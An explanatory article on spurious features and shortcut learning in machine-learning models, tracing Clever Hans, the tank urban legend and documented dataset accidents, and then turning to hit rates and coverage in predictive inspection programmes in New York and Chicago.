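# Spurious features in predictive models: documented cases and what they teach about evaluation

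## What does it mean for a model to rely on the wrong feature?

A predictive model is a program that takes in data about a case, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and outputs a guess about something its user does not yet know, such as the animal shown or the diagnosis. People build most of these models with machine learning, in which a procedure searches past cases with known answers for patterns that connect the cases to the answers. Some of the patterns it finds have little to do with the task. A model meant to find pneumonia in chest X-rays can learn to rely on a marker that one hospital puts on its films, and still be right much of the time. Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse, and *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines it as correct predictions based on the "wrong" features.

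### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, gave free daily shows in a Berlin courtyard with his horse, Hans. Hans tapped out answers with his right forefoot and appeared to add fractions, spell German words, name musical notes and give the day of the week for a date. Von Osten had taught him for four years with wooden pins and a counting frame, rewarding right answers with bread and carrots. Hans also answered some strangers when von Osten was away, which made a simple circus trick seem unlikely. The fullest account is *Clever Hans* (1911) by Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who worked out what the horse was doing.

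That September thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, tested the horse over two days and signed a statement that they had found no tricks. They also thought they could rule out unintentional signs, though only "of the kind which are at present familiar", and they recommended a proper investigation. They took no position on whether the horse could think, but many people believed that a scientific commission had declared that it could, and Stumpf had to correct them again in December.

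Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, ran the investigation that followed. His main test varied whether the questioner knew the answer. For the number cards, he showed Hans a numeral nobody else present could see, then repeated the trial with a questioner who knew it. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no human knew the sum. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that fatigue or confusion could not explain the horse's failures.

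| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know | Correct when the questioner knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tap the number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Find a named word among placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

Across all the series, Hans was right 90 to 100% of the time when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% of the time otherwise. Pfungst attributed those few correct answers to chance. In one exception, Hans got four of fourteen calendar questions right when the questioner didn't know the answers, but the horse's keeper was standing there and happened to know those four dates.

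In a separate experiment, Hans wore large blinders. He gave 2 right answers in 35 trials (6%) when he couldn't see the questioner, against 89% in the 56 trials when he could. Popular retellings tend to merge this experiment with the one that used cards. For example, Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* gives 89% and 6% as his scores when von Osten did and didn't know the answer. It was the card experiment that showed Hans needed a person who knew the answer. The blinders showed that he got the help by sight.

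Pfungst then found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, their heads jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. None of them knew they were doing it. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and did not move until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such trials gave similar results. These trials are stronger evidence than the blinders alone could give, since blinders hide everything about the questioner at once.

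A *feature* is any property of the input that a model can use to make its prediction. For Hans, the features included the numeral on the card, the sound of the question and the tilt of the questioner's head. The *label* is the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, here the correct number of taps. The *intended signal* is the property the makers wanted the model to use, and von Osten wanted Hans to use the numbers. A *proxy feature* predicts the label because it occurs together with the intended signal or with the label. The questioner's head jerk was a proxy feature, and when von Osten asked the questions, it led Hans to the right answer about nine times in ten.

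### Training, testing and shortcuts

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Building one goes roughly like this:

1. The makers collect examples and attach a label to each, say 10,000 photographs marked "cow" or "camel".
2. They shuffle the examples and put some aside, say 2,000, for a *held-out test*: a test on examples that come from the same source but play no part in training.
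3. On the other 8,000, the model makes guesses, and a formula called the loss measures how far each guess is from the label. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to bring the average loss down. It repeats this many times.
4. The makers run the finished model on the held-out examples and report the share it gets right.

In symbols, the third step looks for the parameters θ that make this average as small as possible:

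(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of training examples, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, f_θ(xᵢ) the model's prediction and ℓ the loss. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that this procedure takes no account of which attributes are spurious. If the cows in the photographs stand on grass and the camels on sand, a rule based on background colour can reduce the loss as effectively as one based on the animals. Infinitely many functions fit a given training set perfectly, and Bell and Wang (2024) note in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that developers have only limited control over which one the procedure finds.

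A held-out test reliably detects a model that has memorised its training examples. But because the training and test photos come from the same shuffled collection, the cows in the test photos also stand on grass, and a model that relies on the grass can still score well.

Von Osten reasoned much like a developer who trusts a held-out score. Hans solved problems he had never practised, and von Osten took this as proof that the horse understood what numbers mean. Success on new problems was fair evidence that Hans had not memorised a list of answers. It did not rule out that he was responding to the questioner's head jerk, which accompanied the new problems just as it had the old ones.

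Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy example of a model relying on the wrong feature. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. On pictures that broke the arrangement, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to classify the objects by their position and ignore their shape.

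At least three rules would have passed the first test: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. No number of extra pictures with the original arrangement could tell them apart. Geirhos and colleagues therefore classify rules by the data on which they keep working:

| Kind of rule | Training examples | Held-out test | Test that breaks the incidental pattern | Stars and moons |
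| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overfitting | works | fails | fails | memorise each training picture |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails | go by location |
| Intended solution | works | works | works | go by shape |

A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when the incidental link between a feature and the right answer breaks. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Pfungst introduced one by using a questioner who didn't know the answer. This was a good test because it separated the head jerk from the right answer and changed nothing else.

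The last test in the table is less decisive than it looks. A model that counts pixels would fail a test with shapes of random size, but one that relies on location would pass. Passing therefore shows only that a model does not depend on the particular pattern someone thought to break. The type of model also matters. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have used the location shortcut at all. Shape is the right answer only because people intended it to be, and the network could not have inferred that intention from the training data.

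### Spurious features and their neighbours

A *spurious feature*, as used here, is a proxy feature whose link to the label is incidental to the task and may not hold where the model is used. Researchers dispute what makes a feature spurious, and Bell and Wang found four different standards in the machine-learning literature.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it links the target to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The paper's running example is a classifier that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear on water more often in nature as well as in the dataset, but the correlation between background and label is still spurious if the aim is to classify birds by their bodies. If the aim were to classify them by habitat, the background would be relevant and the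 shape of the bird would be the spurious feature.

Other correlations exist only because of how someone collected the data. If all the waterbird pictures had a photographer's signature and none of the landbird pictures did, the signature would predict the label perfectly in that dataset but be useless outside it. Under this definition, the strength of a correlation doesn't affect whether it is spurious.

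A feature and a label are often correlated because of a *confounder*, a third factor that influences both. A bird's anatomy, for example, affects both where it lives and which category it belongs to. With Hans, the problem determined the right answer and also when the questioner, who had worked out that answer, jerked their head. Some machine-learning papers confusingly use "confounder" for the spurious feature itself, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping the causal meaning. The vocabulary has not settled since, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) aims to unify work that goes by several of these names.

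Three other faults can also make a model look better than it is.

Overfitting means learning quirks of the training examples that new examples from the same source do not share. For example, a network has overfitted if it has memorised every training picture of a star but does no better than chance on new ones. In practice, overfitting differs from a shortcut because an ordinary held-out test exposes it.

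*Leakage* is information about the label that is in the dataset but would not be available when the prediction is needed. *Leakage in data mining*, by Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, describes it as information about the target that a model should not legitimately have. For example, a pneumonia model might use the antibiotics a doctor prescribed after making the diagnosis. A held-out test will usually miss this, because the prescriptions are in the held-out records too. Leakage is common in research. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) gathered 20 papers, from 17 fields, that document errors in machine-learning studies. All 20 reported leakage, and the errors they documented affected 329 studies in total.

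Some spurious features are also leakage. In the KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining competition on detecting breast cancer, the winning team found that the patient identifier carried predictive information. *Breast Cancer Identification*, by Perlich, Melville and colleagues, lists this first among the components of their solution. An identifier has no medical connection with cancer, so the information presumably came from how the organisers assembled the dataset. The identifier is therefore both a spurious feature and leakage, since a new patient's number would not carry that information. The hospital's marker on an X-ray is also spurious, but it isn't leakage, because it is on each new film when the model makes its prediction.

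The last of the three is coincidence in a small sample. Bell and Wang illustrate it with a correlation between the phase of the moon and air quality that disappeared when they drew a new sample. Such coincidences are common when there are many features and few examples. With ten examples and a thousand yes-or-no features set by coin flips, each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the label on all ten, so the chance that at least one does is about 62%. With twenty examples, that chance drops to about one in a thousand.

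Usage varies here too, and Ye and colleagues count sampling noise among the sources of spurious correlation. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Collecting more data from the same source removes a coincidental correlation, but more photographs of cows on grass only reinforce the correlation between cows and grass. Bell and Wang also give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. That correlation will persist however much data is collected, and a model could use it to predict the tides fairly well, even though lighting up the sky would not change them.

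## Which of the well-known stories really happened?

Teachers and textbook writers often introduce spurious features with the story of a neural network that should find tanks but learns to recognise the weather, or one that should tell wolves from huskies but learns to look for snow. Nobody has found good evidence that the tank story happened, and researchers deliberately built a bad wolf classifier. Some less famous accidents did happen, and the people involved described how the mistakes arose and how they found them.

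### The tank story

The best-known version appeared in a 1992 article by Stuart Dreyfus and Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI research. In their telling, the US Army wanted a network to recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees. Researchers photographed a wood with and without tanks and trained a network on some of the pictures. It sorted those and the rest correctly. To check the result, the researchers took more pictures in the same wood, and the network failed completely. Someone finally noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell a wood with shadows from a wood without them.

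The story is a clear example of a shortcut, but the evidence that it happened is weak. The article calls it a "legend" and cites no source. Hubert Dreyfus repeated it almost word for word in a book the same year. Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that Dreyfus had left out the word "legend".

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who spent years looking for the original, collected the known versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. They disagree about almost everything:

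- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, told it in 2008 with the weather reversed, so that the tanks were there on the cloudy days.
- Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 2011 that the two rolls of film had been developed differently and that the researchers found out within hours.
- In Blay Whitby's 2012 textbook, the army drove tanks around the range in the morning and the photographer came back after lunch, so the network learned the angle of the shadows.
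- N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, wrote in 2006 that the task was to tell real tanks from plywood ones.
- A 2002 lecture at Rice University set the story in the Gulf War, with unmanned tanks that did nothing on sunny days and started firing on hazy ones.
- One person remembered hearing it in 1984 about pigeons.

The versions disagree even about what went wrong. In some, the network fails on photographs the researchers had set aside, which would be ordinary overfitting. In others, it passes that test and fails only on photographs from a new shoot.

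Two people left first-hand recollections of early work on tanks. Laveen Kanal, an engineer, wrote in 1991 about a 1962–63 project at Philco-Ford, which he and N.C. Randall had described in a 1964 paper. Their system was designed to detect tanks in aerial photographs, using layers of simple units that each responded to a small patch of the image. Kanal recalled no failure. He wrote that the method worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports, and that the funding then went to a different technology.

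The other recollection comes from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who emailed Yudkowsky in 2013 to say that the story came from him. Yudkowsky posted the email in a discussion titled *Machine learning and unintended consequences*. About fifty years earlier, Fredkin had heard a talk in Los Angeles on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. At the end, he said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Fredkin does not mention in the email whether anyone checked if he was right.

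Branwen thinks these two recollections are about the same research. In his reconstruction, Fredkin put his question to Kanal and Randall, people in the audience repeated it, and over the years people began to retell it as a finding. Nobody published a rebuttal because the Army had classified the results. People retelling the story then added different accounts of how the researchers had discovered the error, until the Dreyfus version became the standard one.

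Branwen calls the result an urban legend for several reasons. No version leads back to a report, a laboratory or a named researcher, and the citations go back no further than Dreyfus. The details change with each telling, as in other urban legends, while the moral stays the same. Fredkin was well connected in a small field and would probably have heard if someone had confirmed his suspicion. Kaufman adds that the story lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts, and that no one who worked on such a project has come forward to correct it.

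The evidence suggests that nobody can trace the story to a real event. Branwen also argues that the research behind the legend could not have had this flaw, because Kanal's group reduced its photographs to black-and-white outlines, which removes overall brightness. This argument holds only if Fredkin was listening to Kanal's group, and he did not name the speaker. He remembered someone training a random net, whereas Kanal wrote that his group set the weights by statistical methods instead of iterative training.

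Branwen expects that rival tank-recognition programmes would have left declassified reports, and at least one did. *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), which the CIA released in 2005, describes a machine that learned to separate aerial images of tanks and other targets from background. Its makers wanted to know whether it could still recognise an image after they rotated or shifted it, and they ran most of their experiments on the same pictures the machine had learned from. Those experiments could not have revealed that the machine was relying on brightness. The mistake could therefore have gone unnoticed in this project too, though that is no evidence that anyone made it.

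### Wolves and snow

The snow classifier comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016), which introduced LIME, a method for showing which parts of an input drove a single prediction. To test whether such explanations help people spot a bad model, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one on 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

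Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning then saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct. The other two were a wolf without snow, which the classifier had labeled a husky, and a husky on snow, which it had labeled a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the explanations.

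| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without the explanations. The students also saw two revealing mistakes, which might not have appeared in an ordinary held-out test.

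Later writers described this as an accident. Branwen quotes a 2017 article in which a network "learned" that wolves appear on snow, although the article's source states that the researchers trained the bad classifier intentionally.

The same paper has a better example of an unplanned fault, though it is rarely retold. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on 20 newsgroups, a standard collection of messages from online discussion groups, and another on a cleaned version without many of the features that do not carry over to other text. The original classifier scored higher on the held-out test (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on a separate dataset about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Anyone choosing by the held-out score would have picked the worse model. Ribeiro and colleagues note that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not generalise.

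### Accidents with a known source

The easiest documented accident to catch happened in a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, where entrants had to identify fish in photographs from fishing boats. Gidi Shperber wrote in 2017 that a standard pretrained network solved the problem almost immediately, then failed on the contest's validation images. According to Branwen's summary, the boat in each photograph predicted the category of fish. The contest exposed the problem because it scored entries on images where the boat did not predict the fish.

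Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, described a case from his own work. His team was building a classifier for 54 classes of insects, which were stored in vials in boxes sorted by class. Student workers photographed the insects in alcohol, one box at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days, so bubble patterns differed between classes. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heatmap of the pixels behind its decisions showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich's account, which Branwen reproduces, gives no error rates, but it is first-hand and explains how the way the specimens were stored came to affect the predictions.

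He recommended randomising the order even when you don't know what you are controlling for. If the students had photographed the vials in random order, each day's bubbles would have appeared with many kinds of insect and so would not have predicted any of them.

The copyright tags in the horse photographs went unnoticed for much longer. The photographs belong to PASCAL VOC, a public collection that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Its makers gathered the pictures automatically from the photo site Flickr, and about a fifth of the horse images had a copyright tag in the lower left corner. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that neither the organisers nor the participants of the PASCAL challenge noticed the tags for many years.

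*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers that both scored well on these images. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the whole picture before scoring it, and the other was a deep neural network. On some horse pictures, heatmaps for the network highlighted the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher-vector model highlighted the tag.

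The researchers confirmed this by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag made the older Fisher-vector model much less confident that the picture showed a horse, but barely affected the network. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". Pfungst's deliberate head movements provided the same kind of evidence.

The model relied partly on copyright notices to recognize horse pictures, but four-fifths of the horse pictures had no notice. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the model's heatmaps by similarity, they found that it also relied on horses with riders, and on hurdles and other riding equipment. People therefore overstate the result when they shorten it, as they sometimes do, to "the model detected copyright notices instead of horses".

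The neural network accepted only square images, so the researchers' software filled in the borders of the others. Pictures of aeroplanes mostly had plain blue sky at the edges, and the network learned to use the resulting border pattern as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps by eye for all 20 categories, and found it only with the automated grouping.

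Other models can pick up the watermark in horse pictures too. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a deep network that learned to treat horses as anomalies among ordinary pictures. Its heatmaps also highlighted the watermarks and the bars and fences around the horses.

*Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (Jackson, Bonner and colleagues, 2020) addresses the real industrial problem of telling two manufacturers' shampoo bottles apart by tiny differences in the printed batch code. In the original data, the pictures of each manufacturer's bottles came from different cameras, and the model learned to recognise the cameras. No one could have found this cue by looking at the pictures.

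To study the fault, the researchers collected 3,090 new photographs. Four people photographed bottles from both manufacturers with five phones, in one room with controlled lighting. The researchers could then add or remove the camera cue by choosing which photographs to train on. They tested every model on the same balanced set.

| Training photographs | Accuracy of one network (ResNet34) |
| --- | --- |
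| All five phones, used equally for both manufacturers | 97.4% |
| Two phones, both used for both manufacturers | 95.7% |
| Two phones for one manufacturer, two others for the second | 50.5% |

The middle row rules out the explanation that the model needed more kinds of phone. When trained on photographs from only two phones, it still did well, even on photographs from the other three. Its accuracy fell to chance when the label could be predicted from the phone during training. Four other network designs showed the same pattern, with accuracies between 50.5% and 57.3% in the last condition.

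Jackson and colleagues then tried to work out how the networks recognised a phone. Randomising the colours made little difference to most of them, which is evidence against white balance as the cue. Networks could often identify the phone from a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which is too small to show much lens distortion. The most likely remaining explanation was faint texture left by each phone's image-processing software, though the researchers did not consider this conclusive.

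### The patient number

When Perlich and colleagues plotted the patient numbers from the KDD Cup 2008, the breast cancer contest they won, they found clear groups:

| Patient number | Patients | With cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 18 patients |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | none |

The pattern also held in the contest's test data. One of the two tasks was to list as many healthy patients as possible without including anyone who had cancer. Models without the patient number typically made their first mistake within about 200 patients, while models with it made theirs at about 1,100. The winners submitted a list of 1,020. They had guessed that the groups came from different hospitals. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases.

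Deleting the patient number would not have solved the problem, because the measurements themselves also contained information about where the data came from. Perlich and colleagues, who won the contest, took only the image regions without cancer and tried to predict the patient's number group from the 117 measurements supplied for each region. For the lowest group they reached an AUC of 0.865, meaning that their model would rank a randomly chosen region from that group above one from outside it 86.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that every entrant had probably benefited from this information without knowing it.

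The same team saw a clearer case of this in another 2008 contest, on predicting which patients caught pneumonia in hospital. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) explains that the organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes from the records. A pneumonia patient with no other illness was left with an empty record, so an empty record became a sign of pneumonia. The team estimated that this trace alone gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.83 for the runner-up's whole model. The winners scored 0.88, and got the same result without the feature they had built to exploit the leak, apparently because their software had found another way to use it.

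Kaufman and colleagues later pointed to disputes over contests in 2010 and 2011 as evidence that leakage was still a live problem.

| Story | Status | Best source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks and weather | No evidence that it happened | Branwen |
| Wolves and snow | Built on purpose | Ribeiro and colleagues |
| Fish and boats | Real accident, known here from a summary | Shperber |
| Insects and bubbles | Real accident, first-hand account | Dietterich, reproduced by Branwen |
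| Horses and copyright tags | Real accident, confirmed by editing pictures | Lapuschkin and colleagues |
| Bottles and cameras | Real accident, then recreated in an experiment | Jackson and colleagues |
| Cancer and patient numbers | Real accident, confirmed on test data | Perlich and colleagues |

### Is the problem exaggerated?

Branwen accepts that datasets can mislead models in this way, but thinks the tank story makes the problem look more common and more serious than it is. Developers now routinely standardise brightness and train on randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each picture. They usually start from a network already trained on a million varied images, and they can check heatmaps before deployment. Branwen argues that if the problem were serious, people could name many deployed systems that it had made useless, instead of relying on a fictional story from the 1960s.

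Branwen's main evidence on how well classifiers transfer between datasets is a 2011 paper by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They trained classifiers to recognize a category of object in one image collection and tested them on the same category in another. A car classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57% on ImageNet's cars and 36% on PASCAL's. A classifier could also guess which collection a picture came from more often than chance. Branwen stresses that performance never fell close to zero, so the classifiers had learned something general about cars.

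That is a fair reading, but the car classifier also lost more than a third of its accuracy. The figures cannot show how much of the loss came from spurious features, because the two collections may also show different kinds of cars from different angles. The figures rule out the extreme view that such classifiers learn only quirks of their dataset, but a particular category or dataset could still have a serious problem.

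The camera experiment is harder to reconcile with Branwen's optimism. All five networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, yet their performance still fell to near chance. Most of the networks could still easily recognise the phones after colours were randomised, which is one of the precautions Branwen lists. Heatmaps are also only a partial safeguard, since Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at them and missed the aeroplane borders. Carter, Jain and colleagues, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, report a related weakness in networks that kept high accuracy on popular benchmarks even without the features people would consider meaningful.

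Branwen also argues that the problem tends to limit itself, because a deployed model's mistakes become new examples that correct it. This requires someone to discover each mistake and add the corrected case to the next round of training. The fisheries contest worked roughly like that, since entrants saw their scores collapse. The horse tag stayed in a public benchmark for years because the test pictures had the same tags, so there were no errors to learn from. In medicine the correction can come too late, because if a model wrongly rules out cancer and the patient goes home, the hospital may not learn of the mistake for a long time.

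None of these cases meets Branwen's challenge on deployed systems, because they come from benchmarks, contests and development projects, and none documents a product that failed in use. Branwen also lists skin-cancer classifiers that responded to rulers or ink marks, but only as possible cases, since doctors may add those marks for good reason. But the list contains only accidents that someone caught. Rosset and colleagues, who routinely looked for leaks, were not certain that they had found all of them in their own projects, and thought that models more often exploit leaks without their developers ever knowing.

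## Can a shop's name predict illegal sales, and what would that show?

Inspectors can't visit every shop often, so some cities use predictive models to decide where to send them first. In the early 2010s New York City did this for cigarette-tax inspections and reported a large improvement. The programme is a useful starting point because the quality of the predictors affected which shops inspectors visited first.

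### New York's cigarette inspections

At the time, a pack of cigarettes cost about $12 in New York and $5 in Virginia, mainly because of taxes. Smugglers could fill a van in Virginia and sell the cigarettes in the city. The sheriff's office, part of the city's Department of Finance, inspected shops for packs without the right tax stamp. Mike Flowers, a former prosecutor who ran the mayor's analytics team, told the technology publisher O'Reilly in 2012 that these inspections had in the past found illegal cigarettes just under 30% of the time. He said the rate was close to 82% with his team's ranking of shops.

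One predictor came from another agency, the Department of Consumer Affairs, which licensed about 150,000 businesses. The team used violations recorded by its inspectors to predict which shops would also break the cigarette-tax rules. The team also used names, but Flowers described this only as a way to match records, since agencies often spelled the same name differently.

A hit rate is the share of inspections that find a violation. Coverage is the share of all illegal sellers that the inspections find, so it also accounts for those whom inspectors never visited. If the sheriff inspected 100 shops and found illegal cigarettes in 82, his hit rate would be 82%. His coverage would be 91% if the city had 90 such shops, but 8% if it had 1,000. Flowers gave no figure for coverage.

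Hit rates also usually fall as inspectors work down a ranked list. The team's figures for another project, on complaints about illegally subdivided apartments, show how much this can matter. Flowers said that when his team sent inspectors the 5% of complaints with the highest fire risk, they found conditions bad enough to order people out in 70 to 80% of them. The NYC Mayor's Office of Data Analytics' *NYC by the Numbers* (2013) instead reports that inspecting 30% of complaints would catch 70% of the bad cases. The city received about 18,000 of these complaints a year, of which about 1,400 were dangerous. Inspectors would therefore make about 5,400 visits and find about 980 dangerous apartments, a hit rate of 18%. The two sets of figures may come from different versions of the filter, but both could be true of the same one.

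Flowers' account also lacks a comparison group. It compares the new hit rate with the old one, but the ranking may not have been the only change. Rutgers' *Why Cheap Cigarettes From Other States Are a Costly Problem* reports that some shop owners hide untaxed packs in secret compartments under counters or above drop ceilings. An officer who knows that a shop ranks high may search it more thoroughly and find more. A fair test would mix shops from the ranked list with shops chosen the old way, over the same months, without telling officers which were which. Flowers did not describe one.

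The hit rate without the ranking is also uncertain. In 2012 the trade association NACS reported on a sweep of 1,700 licensed tobacco shops in which 42% were selling untaxed cigarettes or using counterfeit stamps. If 42% was typical of licensed shops, a hit rate of 82% was about double what inspectors would have got without the ranking, rather than nearly triple. But CSP Daily News's coverage of the sweep didn't explain how the sheriff had picked the shops, so the 42% may also be unrepresentative. The New York Times, as quoted in Planetizen's *Big Data Brings Big Benefits to Bloomberg's New York* (2013), credited the team with doubling the hit rate.

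A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, as Chicago's experience shows. In 2015 the city's health department began using a model to schedule restaurant inspections. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019), in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, found that routine inspections then turned up several kinds of critical violation more often. They reasoned that if the model was catching problems earlier, inspections prompted by complaints should find fewer of them, but the rate at which those inspections found violations also rose. City staff told the researchers that changes to the inspection programme, made after feedback from the state, could explain the increase.

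Kannan and colleagues also give an example of a high hit rate with low coverage. Chicago tried a system that flagged restaurants using Google users' searches and locations. It had a hit rate of 52.3%, compared with 22.7% for routine inspections in the same months. But it led to only 132 inspections, compared with 9,495 routine ones, so it identified about 69 restaurants with violations, while routine inspections identified about 2,155.

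A high hit rate also doesn't mean that there is less smuggling, because it is easier to get one when more shops sell untaxed cigarettes. Researchers collected littered cigarette packs from New York's streets and checked them for the city's tax stamp. Rutgers reports that 39.3% had it in 2011, 23.7% in 2015 and 16.6% in 2024. This doesn't prove that inspections failed, since evasion might have grown faster without them, and people who litter may not be typical smokers.

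### Asking the inspectors

Flowers's team did check whether its predictors made sense, at least for the model of fire risk in apartments. The analysts combined records from about 19 agencies on all 900,000 buildings in the city, including unpaid property taxes, foreclosures and building age, and compared them with about five years of fires. When some features correlated strongly with fires, the team asked inspectors from the buildings and fire departments whether these matched their experience. The inspectors confirmed that the places that had fires tended to have many rat complaints and had been in serious disrepair beforehand.

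This check is easy to do, and it would probably have caught something like the patient number in the breast cancer contest. An inspector would find it hard to explain why an arbitrary number should predict fires. The check is weaker against a plausible but misleading predictor, because the analysts found the pattern first and then asked people to confirm it, and people can often think of a reason for a pattern they have been shown.

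The first version of the fire department's own inspection system weighted its risk criteria according to focus-group discussions. It did about as well as inspecting buildings at random, and at first slightly worse. The analytics team then set the weights using past fires. With those weights, inspecting 25% of the buildings would find about 70% of the dangerous ones. According to the NYC Mayor's Office of Data Analytics, veteran firefighters could list the criteria for a dangerous building nearly as well as a regression could. But they apparently couldn't judge how much each one mattered. The office used a map of past fires to illustrate the gain, so some of the improvement may be overfitting.

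### An invented case

There doesn't seem to be a documented case in which a shop's name strongly predicted contraband, but some real situations come close. The City (2024) described unlicensed cannabis shops in New York with names like Zaza City ("zaza" is slang for strong cannabis), while the rules barred licensed shops from using such slang in their advertisements. A name like that may well be a good clue that a shop is unlicensed, but no model was involved. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, includes a prompt for spotting fraudulent online sellers partly by whether the shop's name looks like that of an established business. The prompt instructs the model to consider a web search if the name seems generic, suspicious or unfamiliar. This is sensible because a new and honest shop would also have an unfamiliar name.

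The following example is therefore constructed. A city has 1,000 shops, and 200 of them sell contraband cigarettes.

| Group | Shops | Sellers | Hit rate if all are inspected | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All shops | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 100% |
| Certain word in the name | 150 | 90 | 60% | 45% |
| Past tax violations | 100 | 45 | 45% | 22.5% |

The name is a better guide than past violations for deciding which shops to visit next week. In 100 visits, inspectors will find about 60 sellers if they choose at random among the shops with the word, 45 if they visit every shop with a past violation, and about 20 if they choose at random from the whole city. The pattern is also too strong to be a coincidence. If the word had nothing to do with contraband, about 30 of the 150 shops with the word would be sellers, and a count above 45 would be very rare.

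The word can help predict illegal sales without having any effect on them. If the city made all 150 shops take it off their signs, there would still be 200 sellers. Erasing past violations from the files wouldn't stop anyone from selling either, so the record is also useful for prediction without being a cause. But a past violation is evidence of something the shop did, while the word might be in the name for any number of reasons.

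### When sellers react

Now suppose the sellers work out what the inspectors are looking for, and 60 of the 90 sellers with the word in their shop's name drop it. That leaves 90 shops with the word, of which 30 are sellers. The hit rate falls from 60% to 33%, and past violations become the better predictor. An official who saw only the hit rate might think that the contraband trade was shrinking, but there are still 200 sellers, and 170 of them are now in the group that the inspectors ignore.

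The hit rate might not even fall. Honest shopkeepers also dislike inspections, and if 40 of the 60 honest shops dropped the word too, 30 of the remaining 50 shops would be sellers. The hit rate would still be 60%, but inspectors would find 30 sellers instead of 90.

Sellers can also get rid of a bad record. Flowers described New York shop owners with too many violations "flipping" their licence. The owner paid someone else about $5,000 to apply for a licence at the same address, then kept running the shop with a clean record. If 30 of the 45 sellers with past violations in the invented city did this, only 15 of the remaining 70 shops with a record (21%) would be sellers, so inspecting those shops would be barely better than choosing at random.

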